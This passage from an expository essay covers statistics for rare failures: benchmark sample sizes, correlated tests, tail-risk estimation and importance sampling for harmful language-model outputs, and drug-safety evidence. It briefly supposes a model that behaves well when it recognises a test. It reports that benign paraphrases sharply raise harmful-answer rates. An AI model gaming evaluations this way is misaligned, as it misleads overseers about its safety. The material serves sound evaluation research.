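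The calculations so far assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. In their example, she is 75% confident before testing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Clean tests raise her confidence at first, but past a certain point more of them lower it, because a very long clean run could mean that the test cases are unusually easy or that the scorer is missing failures.

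A system that may have no faults at all escapes part of this problem, because further clean tests cannot then reduce confidence. They can raise it only so far, though. Let θ be the prior probability that the system is faultless, φ the probability that its test results are positively correlated, and b the failure rate to be ruled out. With unlimited clean testing, the most cautious confidence approaches

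θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ at 70%, φ at 10% and b at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 87.5%. In the worst case, correlation is perfect and every later test repeats the result of the first, so a million passes give no more evidence than one. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would produce this kind of correlation. Salako and Zhao apply the faultless case to simple nuclear protection systems, but say that nobody can expect self-driving software, which relies on machine learning, to be faultless, and the same is surely true of language models.

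### Where modest benchmarks are enough

Small tests can still be useful. In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and objects to the growing view that these benchmarks are close to worthless. A benchmark's usefulness depends on which failure rates it can rule out.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at rate p and that it fails at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run of n prompts is

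[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

A smaller value of this number means the clean run is stronger evidence for the lower rate. The table shows how many clean, independent prompts different standards of evidence require.

| Standard | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model failing at rate p passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
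| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least the 299 prompts needed to meet the 5% standard at this failure rate. The largest, with 2,100 prompts, meets every standard in the first column.

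Many claims that matter to ordinary users concern failure rates of this size, and testing them takes a modest amount of work. For example, to support a claim that a model gives harmful medical advice in less than 0.5% of conversations, a developer needs about 600 clean conversations, provided that they are independent and typical of real use.

Kaur also shows how to choose the standard. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds between the two hypotheses. The regulator should approve the release only if the test cuts the odds of the higher rate to a hundredth. For a rate of 1 in 100, that takes 915 clean prompts, which is a practical number to run.

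Comparing two models takes more prompts than showing that one model's failure rate is below a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, they would have only about a 23% chance. So a benchmark may be large enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time but too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor.

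Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumptions, since developers publish few real ones. The eight suites also measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. These weaknesses matter for judgements about particular benchmarks but don't affect the table, because the formula works for any failure rate a reader considers plausible.

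### Where a clean sheet means little

The same 520 prompts are far less useful for detecting rarer failures. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 passes all of them 59.4% of the time. A clean run is 0.77 times as likely from this model as from one that fails half as often, so someone who began with even odds between the two would still give the higher rate a probability of about 43%. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 passes all 520 prompts 94.9% of the time, and would pass even the suite of 2,100 prompts 81% of the time.

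When failures are rare enough, finding one also shifts the odds more than finding none. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, Kaur finds that this holds below a failure rate of about 1.33 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, a single failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.3. At 1 in 100,000, a single failure nearly doubles the odds, and a clean run leaves them almost unchanged.

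Above the crossing point the order reverses. In 520 prompts, we expect about five failures if a model fails 1% of the time and between two and three if it fails half as often, so finding exactly one favours the lower rate. But this comparison only counts failures. If testers can reproduce the failure, they also learn that the model is capable of it, which no number of clean prompts could have ruled out.

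Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit is debatable, because a developer who automates both writing and scoring could run millions of prompts, though it would be hard to make that many independent.

Failures become more common under a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers, so a feasible benchmark may be able to put an upper limit on their rate. Other methods extrapolate from how close a model comes to failing, which requires fewer samples but further assumptions. Kaur extends the likelihood-ratio calculation to attack campaigns, counting each whole campaign as one test.

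### When 520 prompts are not 520 tests

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less than a full test's worth of information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each cluster has m prompts, and the correlation between results within a cluster is ρ, the effective sample size is

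n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten versions each, and the correlation is 0.1. The denominator is then 1.9, so the benchmark is equivalent to about 274 independent tests, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With 25 versions per template and the same correlation, it is equivalent to about 153 independent tests, and the bound is about 2%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the formula for independent tests is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

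A similar problem arises when testers sample several answers to the same prompt. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

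### From the test to real use

Even a very large independent sample can limit the estimated failure rate only for the kinds of requests that testers sampled. Suppose a benchmark contains no requests in Zulu, and a model fails on every request in Zulu. The model can still pass the benchmark, however large it is. If 1% of real requests are in Zulu, the model will fail on at least 1% of them, and if all of them are in Zulu, it will fail every time. A clean benchmark result therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real use without an assumption about how the benchmark's requests relate to real ones.

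One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than k times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use is then at most k times the rate in the test. If k is 10, a clean run of 520 independent prompts puts an upper bound of about 5.7% on the real failure rate. The assumption needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the test prompts with usage records.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the users' queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but not that they misrepresent attacks, which they are supposed to resemble. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

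Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about conventional software, writing that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment and that engineers could not predict it in one environment from tests in another. A developer can sample recent traffic from ordinary users and assume that next month's will be similar, but can't assume the same about traffic from attackers.

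## Estimating failures too rare to observe

When testers only count failures, they can't tell whether a model that answered safely was certain to refuse or would have given dangerous help once in a thousand tries. They can instead measure how close the model comes to failing on each request in a small test, and extrapolate to a much larger number of requests. Or they can sample outputs from a version of the model in which the failure is common, and correct for the difference between the versions. Both methods can estimate rates far below the limit set by the rule of three, but they need assumptions that counting does not.

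### How much a single answer hides

Testers can estimate a request's elicitation probability, which contains information that a count does not capture, by sending the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests, five models with public weights and no jailbreaks. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and a second model judged which were harmful.

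| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000.

The judge may account for some of the increase. If it flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But the rarer the failure, the more accurate the judge has to be, and this applies to every method below that uses a judge.

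### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a large deployment will be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Q(100), for example, is the cutoff for the top 1% of requests. The highest elicitation probability among n requests should be roughly Q(n). To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, a tester therefore has to estimate Q(100,000) from a test of perhaps 1,000.

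The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel shape, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They first convert each elicitation probability q to a score:

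ψ = −ln(−ln q)

The score rises with q. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the share of requests that score above each level:

ln(share of requests above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one request in n reaches:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The last step converts this score back to a probability:

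Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Together these equations make −ln Q(n) a power of n, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives a Q(100) of about 1 in 3,000 and a Q(1,000) of about 1 in 55. Then −ln Q falls from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, it will be 2 at 10,000 requests and 1 at 100,000. The worst request should then have an elicitation probability of about 14% among 10,000 requests and 37% among 100,000, compared with about 2% in the test.

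### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, even if the model never produces it.

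The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, so fitting only the top of the distribution is an improvement.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses were on probabilities close to zero, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method did better in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In that experiment, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each request and looked for a key piece of information.

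The longest of these forecasts extrapolated from 100 requests to 90,000, almost three orders of magnitude. Popular models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but extrapolating from 1,000 requests to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast that long.

The method also needs near misses, and Model B has none because it fails only on the type that makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. A test of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 90% chance of containing none of that type. Every elicitation probability in the test would then be zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from, even though a set of 100,000 requests would almost certainly include one on which Model B fails every time.

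Even with a perfect fit, the forecast, like a benchmark result, holds only for requests like those in the test, because Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Their simulated attackers do not adapt, although the researchers acknowledge that real ones may. An attacker who finds a promising request and tries variations on it is sampling from a much more dangerous distribution. The forecast "worst-query risk" is the highest elicitation probability among n random draws, which can be far lower than what a deliberate search would find.

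### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. Engineers and financial analysts have long used it to estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a model's true failure rate on some request is 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 answers expects 0.05 failures and will probably see none. Suppose she also has a version of the model that fails half the time, and that each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from this version as from the real model. She draws 500 answers from it and gets about 250 failures. She counts each failure as 1/5,000, or 0.0002, of a failure, which gives

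250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001

This is the true rate. In practice the factor differs from answer to answer, so she calculates a weight for each one. With r(y) for the probability of answer y under the real model, s(y) for its probability under the sampling version, and fail(y) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N answers is

(1/N) × Σ [r(y)/s(y)] × fail(y)

The estimate is correct on average as long as the sampling version has some chance of producing every failure that the real model can produce. Its precision depends on two other things, according to a formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*:

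(standard error / true rate)² = (1/N) × [(1 − f)/f + D/f]

Here f is the share of sampled answers that fail. D measures how much the mix of failures in the sampling version differs from the mix in the real model, and is zero if the mixes are the same. In the example, f is one half and D is zero, so the standard error is about 4.5% of the true rate. To match that precision by counting failures, the tester would need five million answers from the real model.

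### Results on real models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same 313 requests and five models. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the sampling version and compared the results with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. Most estimates agreed closely with the counts. They report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They could not check estimates for much rarer failures, because even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, only one failure is expected in 10,000 ordinary answers. They excluded requests with no failures in the direct count from the comparison.

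Yang and colleagues wanted to check much lower rates, so they chose events whose true probability they could calculate. Most of their 319 events are a particular word appearing in the output, such as "Sorceress" in a story. At each step of an ordinary output, the model assigns that word a probability, and adding these up over many outputs gives a precise rate even if the word never appears. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion.

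The rarest events had probabilities of about one in a billion. For word events on GPT-2 with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues needed about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens to get 95% of their estimates within a factor of ten. Counting would have taken about 92 million outputs. Preparing each sampling version took another 38,400 outputs, so the method reduces the total only for rare events. With just 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 15.

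Errors were larger on Gemma-2. The method's advantage over counting also shrank for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method needed at best about 200 times fewer outputs than counting, and for the more common combinations counting took less compute overall. Dangerous failures are usually more like these combinations than like a single word, because a model can word harmful advice in many ways.

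In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz tested a related method on insecure computer code. They used versions of the model Qwen3-8B that they had further trained to write secure code. One failure was comparing two passwords with an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. For each estimate, they judged 1,024 outputs from a version in which the failure was common. They then worked out how quickly the failure rate falls as that version approaches the real model, and extrapolated the trend on a logarithmic scale. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 outputs, so counting them directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

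### When the sample misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can go wrong when the sampling version hardly ever produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers, and its failures are of two kinds. It produces the first kind once in 100,000 answers and the second kind nine times in 100,000. The sampling version produces the first kind in half its answers and the second kind once in a million.

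A tester who draws 500 answers will see about 250 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. Each failure gets a weight of 0.00002, so her estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. D is about 400,000 and the true standard error is 40 times the rate she wants to measure, but she cannot learn this from her sample because D depends on failures she has not seen. Because she has seen many failures, all with the same weight, she would calculate a standard error of only 4.5% of her estimate.

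There is a 0.05% chance that one failure of the second kind turns up. Its weight would be 90, and her estimate would jump to 18%. The method is still correct on average, because one enormous overestimate balances thousands of moderate underestimates, but a developer who makes only one estimate will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues found this pattern in real code. They applied ordinary importance sampling to the same outputs they used for the trend method, and compared both estimates with direct counts. The table shows four of their cases. Each estimate is given as a multiple of the direct count, so 1 would be exact. The last column shows the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appeared in the sample.

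| Failure rate by direct count | Trend estimate | Importance sampling estimate | Share of failures that the sample covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 81 in 10,000 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 100% |

In the first case, importance sampling gave a rate almost 80 times too low. The 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, far below the true rate. The researchers could explain the error only because they had already counted failures in the real model, and a developer who could do that would not need the estimate.

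Using two methods that rely on different assumptions is a partial safeguard. The trend estimate assumes that the trend stays straight, but not that the sample contains every kind of failure. In the first case the two estimates differed by a factor of about 100, so any developer who computed both would have had reason to doubt them. In the second case both were too low, by factors of about 8 and 24, so rough agreement between methods is weak evidence that either is right.

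Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the sample has missed something. Such omissions are easier to avoid with their word events, because the researchers know exactly what to look for. But a developer who wants to estimate the probability that a model gives any dangerous help has no complete list of the forms that help could take.

### Which requests an estimate covers

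Importance sampling estimates the elicitation probability of one request at a time, and that probability can change enormously with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to defeat the safeguards. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For a rewrite that asked about "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%.

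Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original wordings, and to 61% when the researchers used the most dangerous rewrite of each request.

Testers can deal with different wordings by estimating many requests and looking at how the results are distributed. If F(τ) is the share of requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new requests exceeds τ is

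1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues calculated F from 30% of the rewritten requests and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. The test was easy because they divided the rewrites at random, so almost every request in the larger group had a paraphrase in the smaller one. The result supports forecasts for more requests of the same kind but provides little evidence about new kinds.

An outside tester usually can't use importance sampling on a commercial model, because the weights r(y)/s(y) require probabilities that companies seldom release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long answer, then very long answers have a probability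 of 1 in 100. By repeatedly keeping the prompts with the longest answers and sampling variations on them, testers can reach much rarer events in a few hundred tries. This works for behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length, and is harder to apply when an answer either contains a secret or doesn't.

Eshra and colleagues used the method to study excessively long answers from ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probabilities are defined only for a specified distribution of prompts, so they built one by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. Because hardly any user writes such prompts, they offer the results as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

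For a tail claim about ordinary use, developers can take the requests from recent traffic. When each request has its own elicitation probability, from q₁ to qₙ, the earlier formula for repeated use becomes

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure across many requests can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. A developer who counted only the requests that often fail would miss this risk.

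A worst-case claim requires an upper bound on max f(a), the success rate of the best attack within the budget. Importance sampling can estimate f(a) for any specified attack, even one that succeeds too rarely to observe directly, but it cannot find the attack with the highest rate. A low estimate for one attack also does not bound the rate for another, since an ordinary paraphrase can raise a model's estimated failure rate from one in eight million to more than one in four.

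## How medicine gathers evidence of rare drug harms

Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure only if they know what to look for and where. Medicine has the same problem, because a drug may cause a harm that nobody expected, in patients unlike those in its trials. Doctors and regulators therefore keep gathering evidence after a drug goes on sale, and they often act on kinds of evidence that medicine usually ranks among the weakest.

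### Why trials miss rare harms

Companies run trials before approval mainly to show that a drug works, so they enrol enough people to detect the benefit. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, compared trials, which averaged about 2,200 participants, with observational (non-randomized) studies. If half the participants in a trial of that size take the drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1 in 370 on the risk.

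Many serious drug harms are very rare. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the market after reports of liver failure in about 1 in 40,000 patients, according to *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*. A trial of average size would have had a 97% chance of including no such case among the people taking the drug. In the troglitazone trials, 1.9% of participants had levels of a liver enzyme at least three times the upper limit of normal, which was a warning sign. But such signs help only when researchers know which measurement to watch.

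Trials are also often too short, and they leave out the people most at risk. In *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, Singh and Loke (2012) give the example of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Many smokers have heart disease or psychiatric conditions, but the developer largely excluded such patients from its trials.

Researchers also can't plan to measure a harm that nobody expects. They usually record such events as secondary outcomes, and may depend on participants to mention them. In trials of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease, more of the treated patients had pneumonia, but researchers didn't confirm those cases with X-rays or laboratory tests, so some may have been flare-ups of the lung disease. Researchers may not publish a harm even when they notice it. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper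 1*, quote a researcher whose data showed more harm in the treated group: "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it".

Official evidence hierarchies now make some allowance for rare harms. *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* (Merlin, Weston and Tooher, 2009) describes the ranking that Australia's health research council adopted. According to the ranking's notes, some harms are too rare for trials to capture, and lower-ranked evidence may then be all that researchers can get.

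### Reports from doctors and patients

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to a regulator. The American and European regulators keep two of the world's largest collections of these spontaneous reports, according to *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports*. A report can describe any event, including one that researchers didn't anticipate, so reports are good for detecting unknown harms, but they are a poor measure of how common those harms are. A hundred reports could come from a thousand users or from ten million, many cases go unreported, and there is no comparison group to show how many patients would have fallen ill anyway.

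A single report can still be strong evidence, for example when a patient recovers after stopping a drug, takes it again and has the same reaction. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, count this "positive re-challenge" among the strongest evidence that a drug caused a harm. Recovery after stopping the drug is weaker evidence, because many conditions come and go on their own. Re-challenge works for the same reason that repeating a request distinguishes Model B from Model A, but it isn't possible when the first reaction was fatal.

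Regulators rely heavily on reports. Singh and Loke cite a review of major safety actions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2009, which found that about two thirds relied on spontaneous reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified the highest-ranked evidence available before each product's first withdrawal. For 71% of products, this was case reports or studies of similar rank, and for only 7% was it randomized trials or systematic reviews. The share of withdrawals based on reports fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the latter group included only 26 products.

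These figures show what regulators acted on, and some of the withdrawals may have been mistakes. Of the 462 products, 39% left the market in only one country, so regulators elsewhere may have read the same evidence differently.

### Cohort and case-control studies

Researchers need a comparison to find out whether a suspected harm is real. In a cohort study, they follow people who take the drug and people who don't, and compare how often each group suffers the harm. The cohorts that Golder and colleagues examined averaged about 33,600 people. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who already have the harm, find similar people who don't, and compare how many in each group took the drug. This suits rare harms because nobody has to wait for cases to occur. However, researchers can estimate only how many times more likely the harm is with the drug, and need other data to say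 how common it is.

The main weakness of both designs is confounding. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so treated patients may do worse even if the drug helps them. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, argues that this problem mostly disappears when the outcome is an unexpected harm. For example, if a patient has never taken a penicillin, a doctor prescribing the antibiotic ampicillin can't predict whether the patient will get a rash, so the risk of a rash can't influence the prescription. Ordinary medical records can therefore show how often rashes occur.

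The argument fails when the harm is related to the reason for treatment. Doctors tend to prescribe metformin early in diabetes and keep rosiglitazone and pioglitazone for patients whose diabetes is poorly controlled. These patients may have more heart trouble whichever drug they take, so Singh and Loke consider trials critical for judging the heart risks of rosiglitazone. But they see no obvious reason why a doctor would choose between rosiglitazone and pioglitazone based on a patient's risk, so an observational comparison of the two is more trustworthy.

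### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

The history of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, combines these kinds of evidence. The drug keeps immune cells from entering the brain, according to *Long-term outcome of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy in Austria*. Those cells also protect the brain from the JC virus, which at least half of all people have caught, usually without symptoms. In some patients the virus attacks the brain and causes progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), which can kill or disable them.

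Natalizumab went on sale in the United States in 2004. Doctors soon found three cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), two in patients with multiple sclerosis and one in a patient with Crohn's disease. According to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, the drug's makers voluntarily stopped sales and trials in February 2005.

Three cases would have meant little in a comparison of group means. If a trial has two groups of equal size and the drug has no effect, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three cases will be in the drug group. But PML typically strikes people with impaired immunity, such as patients with HIV or certain blood cancers (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025, *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*). Three cases among patients taking a new drug that acts on immune cells were therefore hard to dismiss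 as coincidence.

Checks of people who had already taken natalizumab found no new cases, and the drug returned to the market in July 2006 with warnings and restrictions. Further cases followed, 42 by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. By then researchers knew how many people had taken the drug, so they could calculate rates from the reports. The first two figures in the table come from *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, the third from *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications*, and the rest from *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*.

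| Patients | PML cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Trial participants, after 17.9 monthly doses on average | 1.00 |
| All patients treated after approval, to spring 2013 | 3.04 |
| All patients treated, to mid-2015 | 3.96 |
| Patients without antibodies to the virus | 0.07 |
| Patients with antibodies, over six years | 17 |
| The same, with earlier immune-suppressing drugs | 27 |

Both later overall rates are above the trial estimate's 95% interval of 0.20 to 2.80. The most likely reason is that the risk rises after about two years of treatment, and the trial participants had received the drug for about 18 months on average. A trial ten times as large would also have missed this rise if it had stopped at the same point.

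The overall rate of about 4 per 1,000 also averages over patients with very different risks. Those with antibodies, a sign of past infection, have a risk hundreds of times that of patients without them. Natalizumab therefore resembles Model B more than Model A, and doctors can use antibody status to protect patients. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* recommends retesting patients without antibodies every six months, because 8.5% to 10.3% of them acquire antibodies each year.

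### Two hierarchies

Vandenbroucke generalizes from cases in which a few odd patients reveal something important. He thinks medicine contains two kinds of research that need opposite hierarchies of study designs. For evaluating a treatment, trials belong at the top and case reports at the bottom. For discovering and explaining causes of disease, the order reverses, because new ideas usually start with a strange case or an unexpected pattern in existing data. The two hierarchies are compatible because the first ranks designs by how far to trust their results, and the second by how likely they are to turn up something new.

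He also suspects that trials have a good reputation partly because researchers use them to test hypotheses that are already plausible. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16. Researchers usually begin a trial when the odds that the treatment works are about even, so a positive result raises the probability to 94%. If they ran trials on hypotheses with a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, like those in a search through thousands of genes, a positive result would raise it only to about 0.016%. Nearly all the positive findings would be false, and trials would look unreliable. A design's track record is therefore a poor measure of its quality, though this doesn't show that observational studies are as good as trials, since randomization still removes confounding.

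Vandenbroucke attributes the hostility between researchers who evaluate treatments and those who explore causes to the different consequences of their errors. A mistake in evaluating a treatment can harm patients, while a mistake in exploring causes mostly wastes time and money. Drug safety doesn't belong clearly to either kind of research, because regulators must often make decisions that affect patients while the research is still exploratory.

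### Why safety has a different logic

Osimani (2014), in *Safety vs. efficacy assessment of pharmaceuticals*, argues that the standards for showing that a drug works are wrong for deciding whether it is safe. Efficacy trials protect mainly against false positives, which would put useless drugs on the market. In safety assessment, the worse mistake is to miss a real harm. Researchers running a trial also start with a treatment and look for its effects, whereas those investigating a harm often start with a sick patient and look for the cause.

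Her most important point is that regulators don't have to accept or reject the hypothesis that a drug causes a harm. They need only decide whether it is probable enough to act on. Let p be that probability, H the damage to patients if the hypothesis is true, and B the benefit they would lose without the drug. Her argument then amounts to withdrawing the drug when

p × H > B, or equivalently p > B/H

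If the damage would be 50 times the benefit, a probability of just over 2% is enough for the expected damage to exceed the benefit. An ordinary painkiller suspected of causing cancer might meet this condition on weak evidence, while a drug that keeps people alive would not.

Osimani applies this reasoning to paracetamol (acetaminophen) and asthma. Asthma became more common as paracetamol replaced aspirin for children, and countries with higher paracetamol sales had more asthma. Comparative studies also found an association, which grew with the dose. Some researchers wanted randomized trials before anyone changed practice. Another researcher, McBride, thought the evidence was already strong enough to stop giving paracetamol to children who had asthma or were at risk of it, and wanted any further research to document that the drug was safe.

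Osimani agrees with McBride on method, but paracetamol is a hard case for her view. Children take it for fevers, and those who are developing asthma may have more chest infections and so take more of it. That would produce an association between paracetamol and asthma in every country, and a stronger one at higher doses, even if the drug were harmless. Several of McBride's lines of evidence may therefore have the same flaw.

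The rule must also account for what patients will use instead. Doctors had taken children off aspirin because of its association with Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, so a warning that led parents to use aspirin again could have done more harm than good. Osimani is right that the threshold for action should depend on the stakes, but when the threshold is low, a small error in p can reverse the decision, so it is more important to estimate p honestly.

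### Evidence about mechanisms

According to *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice*, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson advise researchers to base causal claims on two kinds of evidence. Statistical evidence should show that the cause changes how often the effect occurs, and mechanistic evidence should show how it could do so. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, since an association may be due to confounding and a mechanism that works in a laboratory may make no difference in a patient. Deaton and Cartwright's criticism of trials belongs to the same movement, which *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* calls evidential pluralism.

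Natalizumab is a good example of this advice. Knowing what the drug does to immune cells made three cases far more convincing, but researchers had to count patients to learn whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

Proposed mechanisms can be wrong, however. One theory held that troglitazone damaged the liver because the liver turned it into toxic by-products. But the amount of by-product didn't predict which cells died, and blocking the enzymes that make it didn't protect the cells. Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms, and a regulator who waited for them to agree on one would have left a dangerous drug on sale. Hammad and colleagues, several of whom worked for drug companies, conclude that a drug may cause a harm even if no mechanism is known, and that a theoretical mechanism isn't enough to establish one.

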